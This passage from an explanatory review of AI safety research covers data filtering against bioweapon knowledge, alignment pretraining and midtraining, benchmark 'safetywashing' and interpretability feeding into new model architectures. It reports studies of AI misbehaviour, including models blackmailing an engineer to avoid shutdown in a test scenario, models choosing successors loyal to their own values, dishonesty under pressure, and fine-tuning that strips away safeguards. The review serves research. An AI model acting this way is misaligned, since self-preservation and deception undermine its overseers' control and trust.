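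Qi and colleagues made the effect of safety training reach deeper into an answer by training on answers that begin badly and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) went further by post-training models in stages. Averaged over three models, its method suppressed the text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm shows more clearly in a model's internal activity as a harmful answer goes on, so that activity contains information that the model's behaviour doesn't reflect.

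Shallowness therefore seems to come from common post-training methods, not from post-training itself. But even a model that can refuse at any point in an answer can stop refusing after further training.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Durable safeguards matter most for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of models from the start, so that retraining would have none to restore. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on areas of biology relevant to weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a blocklist, removing about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A milder filter used a small classifier to keep some harmless documents in the last stage of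 training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an unfiltered one, and with unfiltered models that had undergone circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful text. The test covered biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version that did not show the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering. Neither method noticeably harmed general capabilities.

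The methods differed much more under further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas earlier post-training safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the forbidden topics. Leaving this kind of knowledge out of the training data therefore lasts far longer than suppressing it afterwards.

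O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. They think good training data would be harder to get. The harmless test and documents they borrowed cost more than $200,000 to make.

Models trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when a prompt supplies it, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, helped against this. Combining it with filtering resisted a wider range of attacks than either method alone, though no combination withstood the hardest test. This is a practical reason to use both built-in and added safeguards. An attempt to strengthen the filter by teaching the model false biology failed, and often raised its score on the biology test.

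Anthropic ran a similar experiment, described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models' advantage over guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third, while they kept their useful capabilities. For example, if guessing scores 25 percent and the unfiltered model scores 55, the filtered model would score 45. O'Brien welcomed the results as similar to his own, although a cut of a third is much smaller than a fall to chance.

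Companies have begun to use data filtering in their products. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data of its 2025 open-weight model, especially for hazardous biology. Reflection AI also filtered harmful content out of the data for its model Beam. Both models had other safeguards as well, so neither example shows how much the filtering contributed to safety.

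It isn't clear that filtering will keep working as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, which worked better on larger models. But the largest models in the study had about 7 billion weights, and the paper warns that the trend could reverse, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Filters also remove text by topic, so they remove useful knowledge along with dangerous knowledge. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described an alternative that confines dangerous knowledge to separate modules, which the developer can switch on or off.

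### Rewriting harmful text

Filtering training data removes knowledge but doesn't change a model's goals, so a model that knows no virology can still lie to its users or help someone write a threatening letter. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this broader kind of harm and found that removing harmful text could backfire.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, after scoring web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). A language model rewrote the moderately harmful pages to explain what was wrong with them. For example, a page with an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The worst pages became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and those dialogues were then used to write moral lessons. Finally, the researchers scattered a warning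 tag through the unsafe text.

All the models then had the same post-training, which included examples of refusal. At that point they all looked safe, with almost no harmful answers. Maini and colleagues next trained them on school maths problems, which have nothing to do with safety, and tested them again. Each row of the table from the third down adds one change to the row above:

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after maths training | Average capability score |
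|---|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Safest pages only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | – |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Warning tags added | 8.4% | – |

The model trained only on safe pages did worst, probably because it had never learned to recognise a harmful request. The full set of changes cut harmful answers by more than three quarters without clearly reducing capabilities. The last step depends only partly on data. As the finished system writes, it uses the tags to look one token ahead and drop continuations that are likely to be unsafe. Someone running the model could leave out this separate safeguard.

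Maini and colleagues also tried adding the tags only in fine-tuning. The rate after maths training was then about 30 percent, against about 8 percent with tags in pretraining. Pretraining also contained vastly more tagged text, so the comparison can't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of using more tagged text.

O'Brien and colleagues tested several of these models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist further training better than the unfiltered ones. Their explanation is that a filter can catch precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime doesn't depend on precise knowledge. That would explain why filtering worked for biology and failed for general harmfulness, but it is still a guess because nobody has tested both kinds of filtering on the same models.

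### Describing well-behaved AI

Another approach leaves harmful text in the training data and changes how the data portrays AI. The web has many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A language model trained to act as an AI assistant might learn from them that AI systems behave this way.

To test this for *Alignment Pretraining*, the research group Geodesic trained four models with 6.9 billion weights each. It trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, it added synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, that described AI systems behaving badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations. Geodesic then had each model choose between two actions in situations such as designing its own successor, where the bad option was to make the successor loyal to the model's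 own values.

The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 45 percent of the time. Removing discussion of AI reduced this to 31 percent, adding good examples reduced it to 9 percent, and adding bad examples raised it to 51 percent. The good examples also reduced the rate from 40 to 6 percent on textbook questions for which Geodesic had written no matching documents.

Much of the gap remained after post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model with good examples. The added documents lowered the average score on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. But the comparison puts post-training at a disadvantage, because its safety examples dealt mainly with misuse, such as requests for toxic text, while the test was about deception and seeking power. Better-chosen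 post-training examples might have closed some of the gap. The models were also too weak for realistic tests of agent behavior, so Geodesic measured which of two actions a model picked rather than how it behaved.

OpenAI tried the same documents on a much more capable model in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). Researchers took a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, and trained it on 340 million tokens of Geodesic's good or bad examples. This stage, after most of pretraining but before post-training, is called midtraining. The researchers then trained the model on maths, coding and other reasoning questions.

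On Geodesic's own questions, the model trained on good examples did best and the one trained on bad examples did worst, but the differences were smaller than Geodesic's and mostly disappeared in more realistic conversations. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither set of documents made a significant difference on average. In one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI systems did better than the one trained on documents about good ones. OpenAI's researchers had no good explanation, but suggested that either set of documents might make the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. They used only one kind of document and added it late, so their result counts more against this recipe than against pretraining for alignment in general.

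### How later training changes the effect

Anthropic has had more success with documents about its own model, Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the written principles Anthropic wants it to follow, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. They tested models in a fictional scenario where an AI learns that it will be shut down and can blackmail an engineer to prevent it. Training on a large, well-made set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has applied these techniques to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

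Kutasov and colleagues got even better results from chat examples, which belong to post-training. They first used about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the test, but bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas reduced it to about 1 percent, with far fewer examples. So post-training can generalise well if it teaches the reasons for good behaviour. Anthropic used the documents and the conversations together, and does not claim that either would stop a model from cheating if its rewards encouraged cheating.

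Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different sets of intended values, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values, because the same examples can illustrate more than one principle.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how easily this effect breaks. They invented a shipping port where an AI assigns crews to trading runs. The researchers trained some models on documents saying that such an AI follows a charter with strict rules for sharing work fairly, and others on documents saying that it picks the cheapest crew. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters and was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents. They then trained all the models to do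 the job, using 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest.

When the two principles later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had read about the charter. After Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the AI chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. It still knew the charter and endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so a company that tested the model only by talking to it would have missed the change.

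The documents were also a weak substitute for examples, which matters because developers hope that documents will cover situations they can't demonstrate. When fine-tuning demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that wasn't trained on the charter documents. Switching from imitation to reinforcement learning also weakened the documents' effect. In a smaller model that answered without reasoning first, they raised charter-following by 34 points after imitation but only 8 after reinforcement learning.

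These experiments used an artificial task, mostly with one training run per condition, and companies may have better methods. Still, real post-training data almost certainly contain some examples that reward the wrong behavior, and 2 percent is a small share. Midtraining also comes at the end of pretraining, so the fragility Baines and colleagues found might not apply to values that are in the training data from the start.

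### Starting early or late

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) compares early and late training. The researchers had a language model write short comments on about 10 percent of the pretraining documents, in the voice of an assistant with the values they wanted. One model with 3 billion weights was trained on these comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another was trained on the same comments only in the final stage. Both models learned from the same total amount of text and had identical post-training, so only the timing of the comments differed.

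The early model followed the intended values more faithfully and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. The late model did no better on those dilemmas than models that had never seen the comments. The early model's lead on risky choices was about 4 points at 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion training tokens, and about 19 points at the larger size. However, the late comments worked at least as well as the early ones for refusing harmful requests under pressure.

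This is good evidence that timing can matter for values, and some evidence that it matters more as training grows, though two sizes are not much to base a trend on. The early advantage also depended on post-training that taught the assistant to speak in the same voice as the comments, and much of it was lost with ordinary post-training. Since post-training was a single round of imitation, nobody knows whether the early values would survive the long reinforcement learning that companies now use.

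Other studies found less reason to start safety measures at the beginning of pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, models made bad choices 13.2 percent of the time after post-training when the good examples ran throughout pretraining, and 15.2 percent when the examples came only in a short extra stage at the end, which used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when to introduce the rewritten pages, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. Before post-training, the models that were safest in ordinary use were trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent of pretraining. Starting from the first token was best when the system used the tags to steer its answers. Average capability scores ranged from 35.6 to 37.2 percent and were highest for the earliest start.

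Starting late also takes much less computing. Each of Geodesic's pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours of processor time, and Reflection AI's run for Beam took roughly 4 million. A company can't repeat a full training run every time it changes a rule, but it can add documents to a model it already has. OpenAI chose midtraining partly for this reason, expecting companies to be more willing to adopt it.

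The expense also limits what outsiders can find out. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that most academic and nonprofit groups can't afford this kind of research, and that the companies that can are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining. If the early advantage for values keeps growing with scale, it would matter most in the largest models, which independent researchers are least able to train.

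## Safety benchmarks: can safety be measured apart from capability?

The experiments on training data compared versions of the same model that differed mainly in their training. Public claims about safety often rest on weaker evidence, such as a company's new model scoring higher than its old one on a safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). The new model is usually more capable as well, and that may be the only reason it scored higher.

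*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow capability. The title plays on "greenwashing" and means presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

### From test scores to a correlation

Ren and colleagues collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, including school mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. Scores vary more on some tests than on others, so the researchers rescaled each test's scores to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

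A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the rest, so a single number can summarise most of the differences between models. Principal component analysis finds this number by treating each model as a point in a space with one axis for each test, then drawing a line through the points in the direction where they are most spread out. A model's position along the line is its capability score. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the results, and ranged from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

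Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with the safest model at the top, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, −100 percent if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

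Take four invented models, with two capability tests and three safety tests:

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Avoids false beliefs | Resists jailbreaks | Avoids flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.84 | 30 | 55 | 80 |
| B | 50 | 30 | −0.76 | 45 | 75 | 70 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 1.21 | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| D | 70 | 50 | 1.40 | 65 | 60 | 50 |

Because there are only two capability tests and they broadly agree, the method weights them equally. A model's capability score is the sum of its two rescaled results divided by √2. Model A is 1.34 standard deviations below average in knowledge and 1.26 below in maths, so its score is −2.60/1.41, or −1.84.

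In the ranking for avoiding false beliefs, B and C swap places and the others keep theirs. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80 percent. The correlation is 0 for resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and −80 percent for avoiding flattery, because the more capable models flatter more. Four models are far too few to establish any of this, since a random shuffle would give a correlation of 80 percent or more one time in six.

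### Which safety scores rose with capability

Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low. For comparison, they note that the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability tests in their study had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
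|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Copes with sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes against other models | 62.1% |
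| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists jailbreaks found by an algorithm | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves less ruthlessly in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

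QuALITY and GPQA are on the list because researchers use them in experiments on how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of the benchmarks they examined closely follow general capability. They want "AI safety" in machine learning to mean research goals that can be measured separately from capability. They draw on Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that methods able to use more computing power eventually beat cleverer ones that can't. If larger models will be more truthful anyway, they argue, safety researchers should work on problems that will remain or get worse as models grow.

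They also argue that nobody can tell which problems these are by reasoning about them. ANLI and GCG both test whether hostile inputs can fool a model, but only ANLI scores rise with capability. The two versions of the bias benchmark BBQ even correlate with capability in opposite directions. The correlation is −37.3 percent when the text doesn't contain the answer, so that a model might fall back on a stereotype, and 76.8 percent when it does, because the test is then ordinary reading comprehension. BBQ's creators included the second version only for comparison, but Google DeepMind has used it as a safety measure.

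The WMDP result is true almost by definition, since a model scores as safer on the benchmark when it knows less, and more capable models know more. It is still a useful reminder that a model can become more truthful and more dangerous at the same time.

### Removing capability from a score

Sometimes a different formula is enough to separate the two. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. It has two parts:

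$$\text{Brier score}=\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]$$

Here c is the model's confidence in its answer and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, while for another both figures are 90 percent. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the first part is 0 for each. The second part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.09 for the stronger one, which therefore gets the better score just for knowing more. Across chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used only the square root of the first part, the correlation fell to 20.1 percent.

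*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) also separates honesty from accuracy, by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it appears to believe without pressure. A model is inaccurate if it believes something false, and dishonest if it contradicts its own belief. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a correlation of 87.3 percent with accuracy and −59.9 percent with honesty. A test that combined accuracy and honesty could have shown steady progress while models became less honest.

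### Later results

The models that Ren and colleagues tested, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, are long out of date, and so are the exact figures. The division between safety benchmarks and capability benchmarks has also changed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how readily models acting as agents make dangerous choices, measures capability by Chatbot Arena ratings. It reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the highest-rated models and also among the most prone to dangerous choices, while Claude 4 Sonnet, also highly rated, was much less prone to them.

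Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Safety, or Just Capability?* They tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability with two knowledge tests, including GPQA. Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. These results broadly agree with the earlier finding that safety properties differ in how they relate to capability.

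But the exact correlations were unstable. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the set to about 40 models, the correlation for blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16 and the one for jailbreaks rose to 0.34, though both changes could be due to chance. An early set of seven models had shown an apparent trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. They found that a quarter of random seven-model subsets would show a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

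The AgentHarm benchmark shows how a model can look safe because it lacks capability. It scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails counts as safe. The small Llama 3.1 8B was rated the safest of the 18 models tested. Incompetence can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on GPQA but completed far more of the harmful tasks.

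*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, also finds that capability and safety are only partly correlated. It reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than gains in general capability would predict.

### What a correlation leaves open

A correlation across models doesn't show that capability makes models safer. Companies that can afford the most computing power may also do the most safety training, so capability and safety could rise together even if neither affected the other. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that the developer matters. Within companies, the correlations between capability and safety were positive for some and negative for others, and averaged near zero. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety by developer, although each company contributed only a few models.

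Ren and colleagues' figures show that training can change the relationship between capability and safety. The correlation between capability and resistance to human-written jailbreaks was −79.2 percent among base models, which have had no post-training, and −31.4 percent among chat models. TruthfulQA is better evidence that capability itself helps, because its correlation with capability was already 69.7 percent among base models. A co-author later said the method makes most sense for comparing models of the same class, or even the same family.

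The cause of a correlation between safety and capability matters if researchers are to leave the correlated problems to the people building larger models. Suppose each generation of models gets more computing power and more safety training, and only the safety training reduces lying. Honesty would still rise with capability. A company that saw the correlation and dropped the safety training would get a more capable model that lies. Ren and colleagues would welcome a training method that tied honesty to capability, since researchers could then move on to other problems. Their view is reasonable as long as companies keep using the method.

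Spearman's correlation also ignores how much a score improves. Four models that scored 50.1, 50.2, 50.3 and 50.4 in order of capability would have a perfect correlation despite behaving almost identically. Ren and colleagues mention "slope", presumably how steeply a safety score rises with capability, but don't define it in their methods. In a comment on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study by adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024), nostalgebraist asked what the term meant and suggested reporting how much scores vary across models instead.

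A property that improves with capability can still be important. Better driving makes a self-driving car safer, whether or not it was funded as safety research. Ren and colleagues don't deny this, but their claim is about where extra safety research does the most good. However, a problem that shrinks as models become more capable may not shrink enough, or soon enough, for people using today's models.

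*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* concedes that a high correlation with capability may only mean that the benchmark does not measure the property it was meant to test. It also concedes that correlations can change. TruthfulQA scores seemed to follow scale less closely when models were weaker, and the essay predicts a similar change for sycophancy. If so, a problem that gets worse with capability today might later improve with it, and research priorities based on today's correlations would need regular revision.

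Ren and colleagues themselves point out that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark worthwhile either. In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues checked, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. The share of safe records that a model recognises as safe was almost uncorrelated with general knowledge, but a model that called every record safe would get a perfect score on this measure. R-Judge's official measure, F1, has the opposite weakness, since always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models.

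Safety can partly be measured apart from capability, but whether something can be measured that way is a poor test of whether it counts as safety. By Ren and colleagues' definition, a more accurate model is not an advance in AI safety even if its accuracy prevents accidents. Russell's bridge engineer would find this odd, because better engineering keeps bridges up. The definition is more useful for dividing up research money than for describing a safe system.

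### Asking researchers to report side effects

A correlation across models also can't show what a particular piece of research did. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) had already proposed measuring that directly, by having researchers report how much a new method improves a safety measure and how much it improves general capabilities. Studies of the alignment tax also compare a model before and after a change, but they look for losses in capability, whereas Hendrycks and Mazeika worry about gains.

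Suppose a model is 90 percent accurate and detects 70 percent of unusual inputs. One method raises detection to 80 percent and leaves accuracy unchanged. Another raises detection to 82 percent but also raises accuracy to 94 percent. Hendrycks and Mazeika would regard the first method as the clearer gain for safety, because extra capability can do harm as well as good. They speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio". Safety and capability have no common unit, so this can't be a literal ratio. Someone still has to judge whether two extra points of detection justify a four-point rise in accuracy.

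Hendrycks and Mazeika don't want safety and capabilities researchers to be rivals, and they want safety built in early, citing an estimate that about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. But they suggest that the most cautious safety researchers avoid any work that also advances capabilities. One critic objected that this would rule out useful work such as RLHF and robustness research. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require advances in capability, and that other people will make those advances anyway.

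To put the idea into practice, they wrote a 15-question "X-Risk Sheet" for authors to attach to their papers. On it, authors explain how their work could prevent a catastrophe, how it improves safety more than capabilities, and how it might speed up dangerous AI. They also tick a box if the work helps with any of a long list of general goals, such as reasoning, efficiency and helpfulness.

Critics doubted that the sheets would change anyone's behaviour. One compared them to the forms that psychology students complete before running an experiment, which most treated as box-ticking. Critics also worried that the sheets would increase safetywashing by pressing researchers to claim a safety benefit for work that had none. A researcher who worked for Hendrycks replied that people already make such claims in conversation and blog posts, where they can adjust them to the audience, and that an answer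 on a sheet gives others something definite to challenge. The researcher would require the sheet only from authors who claim to work on safety or want safety funding.

In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues completed an X-Risk Sheet, a questionnaire about how research affects existential risk from AI, for their work on representation engineering. This method finds concepts such as honesty in a model's internal activity and then strengthens or weakens them. They wrote that the method nudges a fixed model and so does not improve general capabilities "in any broad way". They listed one possible harm, which is that people might worry less about deception by AI systems and race harder to build them.

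But their own appendix reports gains on five ordinary question-answering benchmarks. Choosing answers based on the models' internal activity averaged about 68 percent accuracy, compared with 62 percent for standard prompting with examples. One of the five, ARC Challenge, later became part of the capability score in *Safetywashing*. The answer on the sheet is defensible, since the method mostly draws out knowledge that the model already has. Still, Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to report this kind of side effect, and the sheet doesn't mention it. A reviewer who compared the sheet with the appendix could have asked for an explanation, but if nobody makes that comparison, the sheet is only a self-assessment.

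## Interpretability findings that improved AI designs

Researchers filling in an X-Risk Sheet can report side effects in their own experiments but not what other people will later build on the results. In 2022 the AI company Anthropic published safety-motivated research on how language models use the earlier parts of a text. Within a year, other researchers had used the finding to design faster language models.

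### Induction heads

The layers of a transformer contain attention heads, small units that each bring information forward from particular earlier tokens. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. For example, once a story has mentioned "Harry Potter", the model is more likely to predict "Potter" after "Harry".

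If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, predicting B takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head adds to each token some information about the token just before it, so B now includes information about A. When the model reaches the second A, the later head finds B by matching that information and raises B's probability. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer isn't enough because nothing links B to the second A until the earlier head adds this information. The rule works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

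Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding a model's internal structure would help researchers fix its safety problems and anticipate those of later models. They argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it processes more of it. They followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they switched off an attention head. Early in training, models with more than one layer suddenly became much better at using context, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match.

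Switching off the induction heads in small models removed much of their ability to learn from context, but the evidence linking these heads to that ability was mainly correlational in large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance on a pattern-learning task without their induction heads. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse without them but still beat chance.

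### H3

Attention is expensive because it compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State space models avoid this by keeping a memory of fixed size:

$$m_i=Pm_{i-1}+Ru_i$$

Here u_i is the input at token i, m_i is the memory after that token, and P and R are grids of numbers learned in training. The model computes its output from the memory, so each new token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is. These models did well on sound but were clearly worse than transformers at language.

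In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the work on induction heads to find out why state space models were worse than transformers at language modeling. They tested small models on two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special marker appears in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model has to produce the token that followed the marker the first time. The recall task lists several pairs of letters and numbers and then repeats one of the letters, so the right answer to "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" is 2. Existing state space models did badly, and Fu and colleagues concluded that the models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens at different places in the text.

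They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both:

$$\text{output}=Q\odot\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K)\odot V\big)$$

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, and the two SSMs are state space models. In the recall example, the shift model keeps the previous token. When the 2 arrives, the multiplication lets it through because the previous token was "a", and the diagonal model stores it. The 4 is blocked because it follows "c". When "a" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves the stored 2. The layer does much the same job as two attention heads without comparing every pair of tokens.

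Fu and colleagues then trained larger models on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Design | Induction task | Recall task | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
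| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 closed most of the gap with the transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer. A hybrid with 1.3 billion weights also generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. But the older Gated State Spaces design, which had failed the induction task, did almost as well as H3 when both had two attention layers. The insight from induction heads therefore mattered a lot for models without attention but very little for the hybrids. The tasks also predicted language performance imperfectly, since Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both of them but slightly better on web text.

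### Hyena and Mamba

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) took the same approach further, extending the set of artificial tasks and using them to choose between designs. The resulting layer, Hyena, replaces H3's state space models with long filters that can combine information from anywhere in the text. On a recall task with 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 percent. None of the other attention-free designs scored above 2.3 percent, and the transformers ran out of memory. Yoshua Bengio, who later founded LawZero, was a coauthor.

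At about 350 million weights, Hyena roughly matched a transformer's perplexity with about 20 percent less training computation. The Hyena layer ran twice as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on 8,000 tokens and 100 times as fast on 64,000, but it was slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens. Poli and colleagues also found that the designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on a large collection of real text. If that holds generally, a developer can reject a weak design after a test that takes little computation. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) describes recall as a popular test of this kind for new architectures.

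Tri Dao, who had worked on both H3 and Hyena, then designed another architecture, Mamba, with Albert Gu. They kept the induction task but decided that the earlier papers had explained it wrongly. H3 and Hyena rely on multiplication to make the output depend on the content of the text. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that this can't cope with gaps of varying length, because the rule for updating the memory is the same at every token. On a copying task with random gaps, H3 scored 57.0 percent and Hyena 30.1 percent. In Mamba, the update depends on the current token. In the simplest case,

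$$m_i=(1-g_i)m_{i-1}+g_iu_i$$

where the model calculates g_i, a number between 0 and 1, from the token itself. If g_i is near 0, the memory ignores the token, and if it is near 1, the token replaces what was there. Mamba scored 99.8 percent on the copying task. After training on induction sequences of 256 tokens, it solved sequences of more than a million, whereas no other design coped with more than twice its training length. On ordinary language, a Mamba model with 3 billion weights matched transformers of twice its size and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

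NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models combine Mamba layers with attention and can handle texts of up to a million tokens (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). The largest has 550 billion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). Other developers have built on the Nemotron family. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes further training of a smaller Nemotron model on material that includes Welsh laws and debates. Hybrids like these have become a serious design for large models, though pure versions have not replaced transformers. After the H3 and Hyena papers came out, a user of the Alignment Forum thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art.

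The discovery of induction heads accounts for only part of the improvement. State space models already existed, and most of the gain in speed comes from their fixed-size memory. The recall task is also older, since Fu and colleagues trace it to a 2016 paper. The interpretability work gave them a reason to think that such simple tasks mattered for language. Someone might have noticed the same weakness by testing the models on real text, but probably later.

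### Whether this happens often

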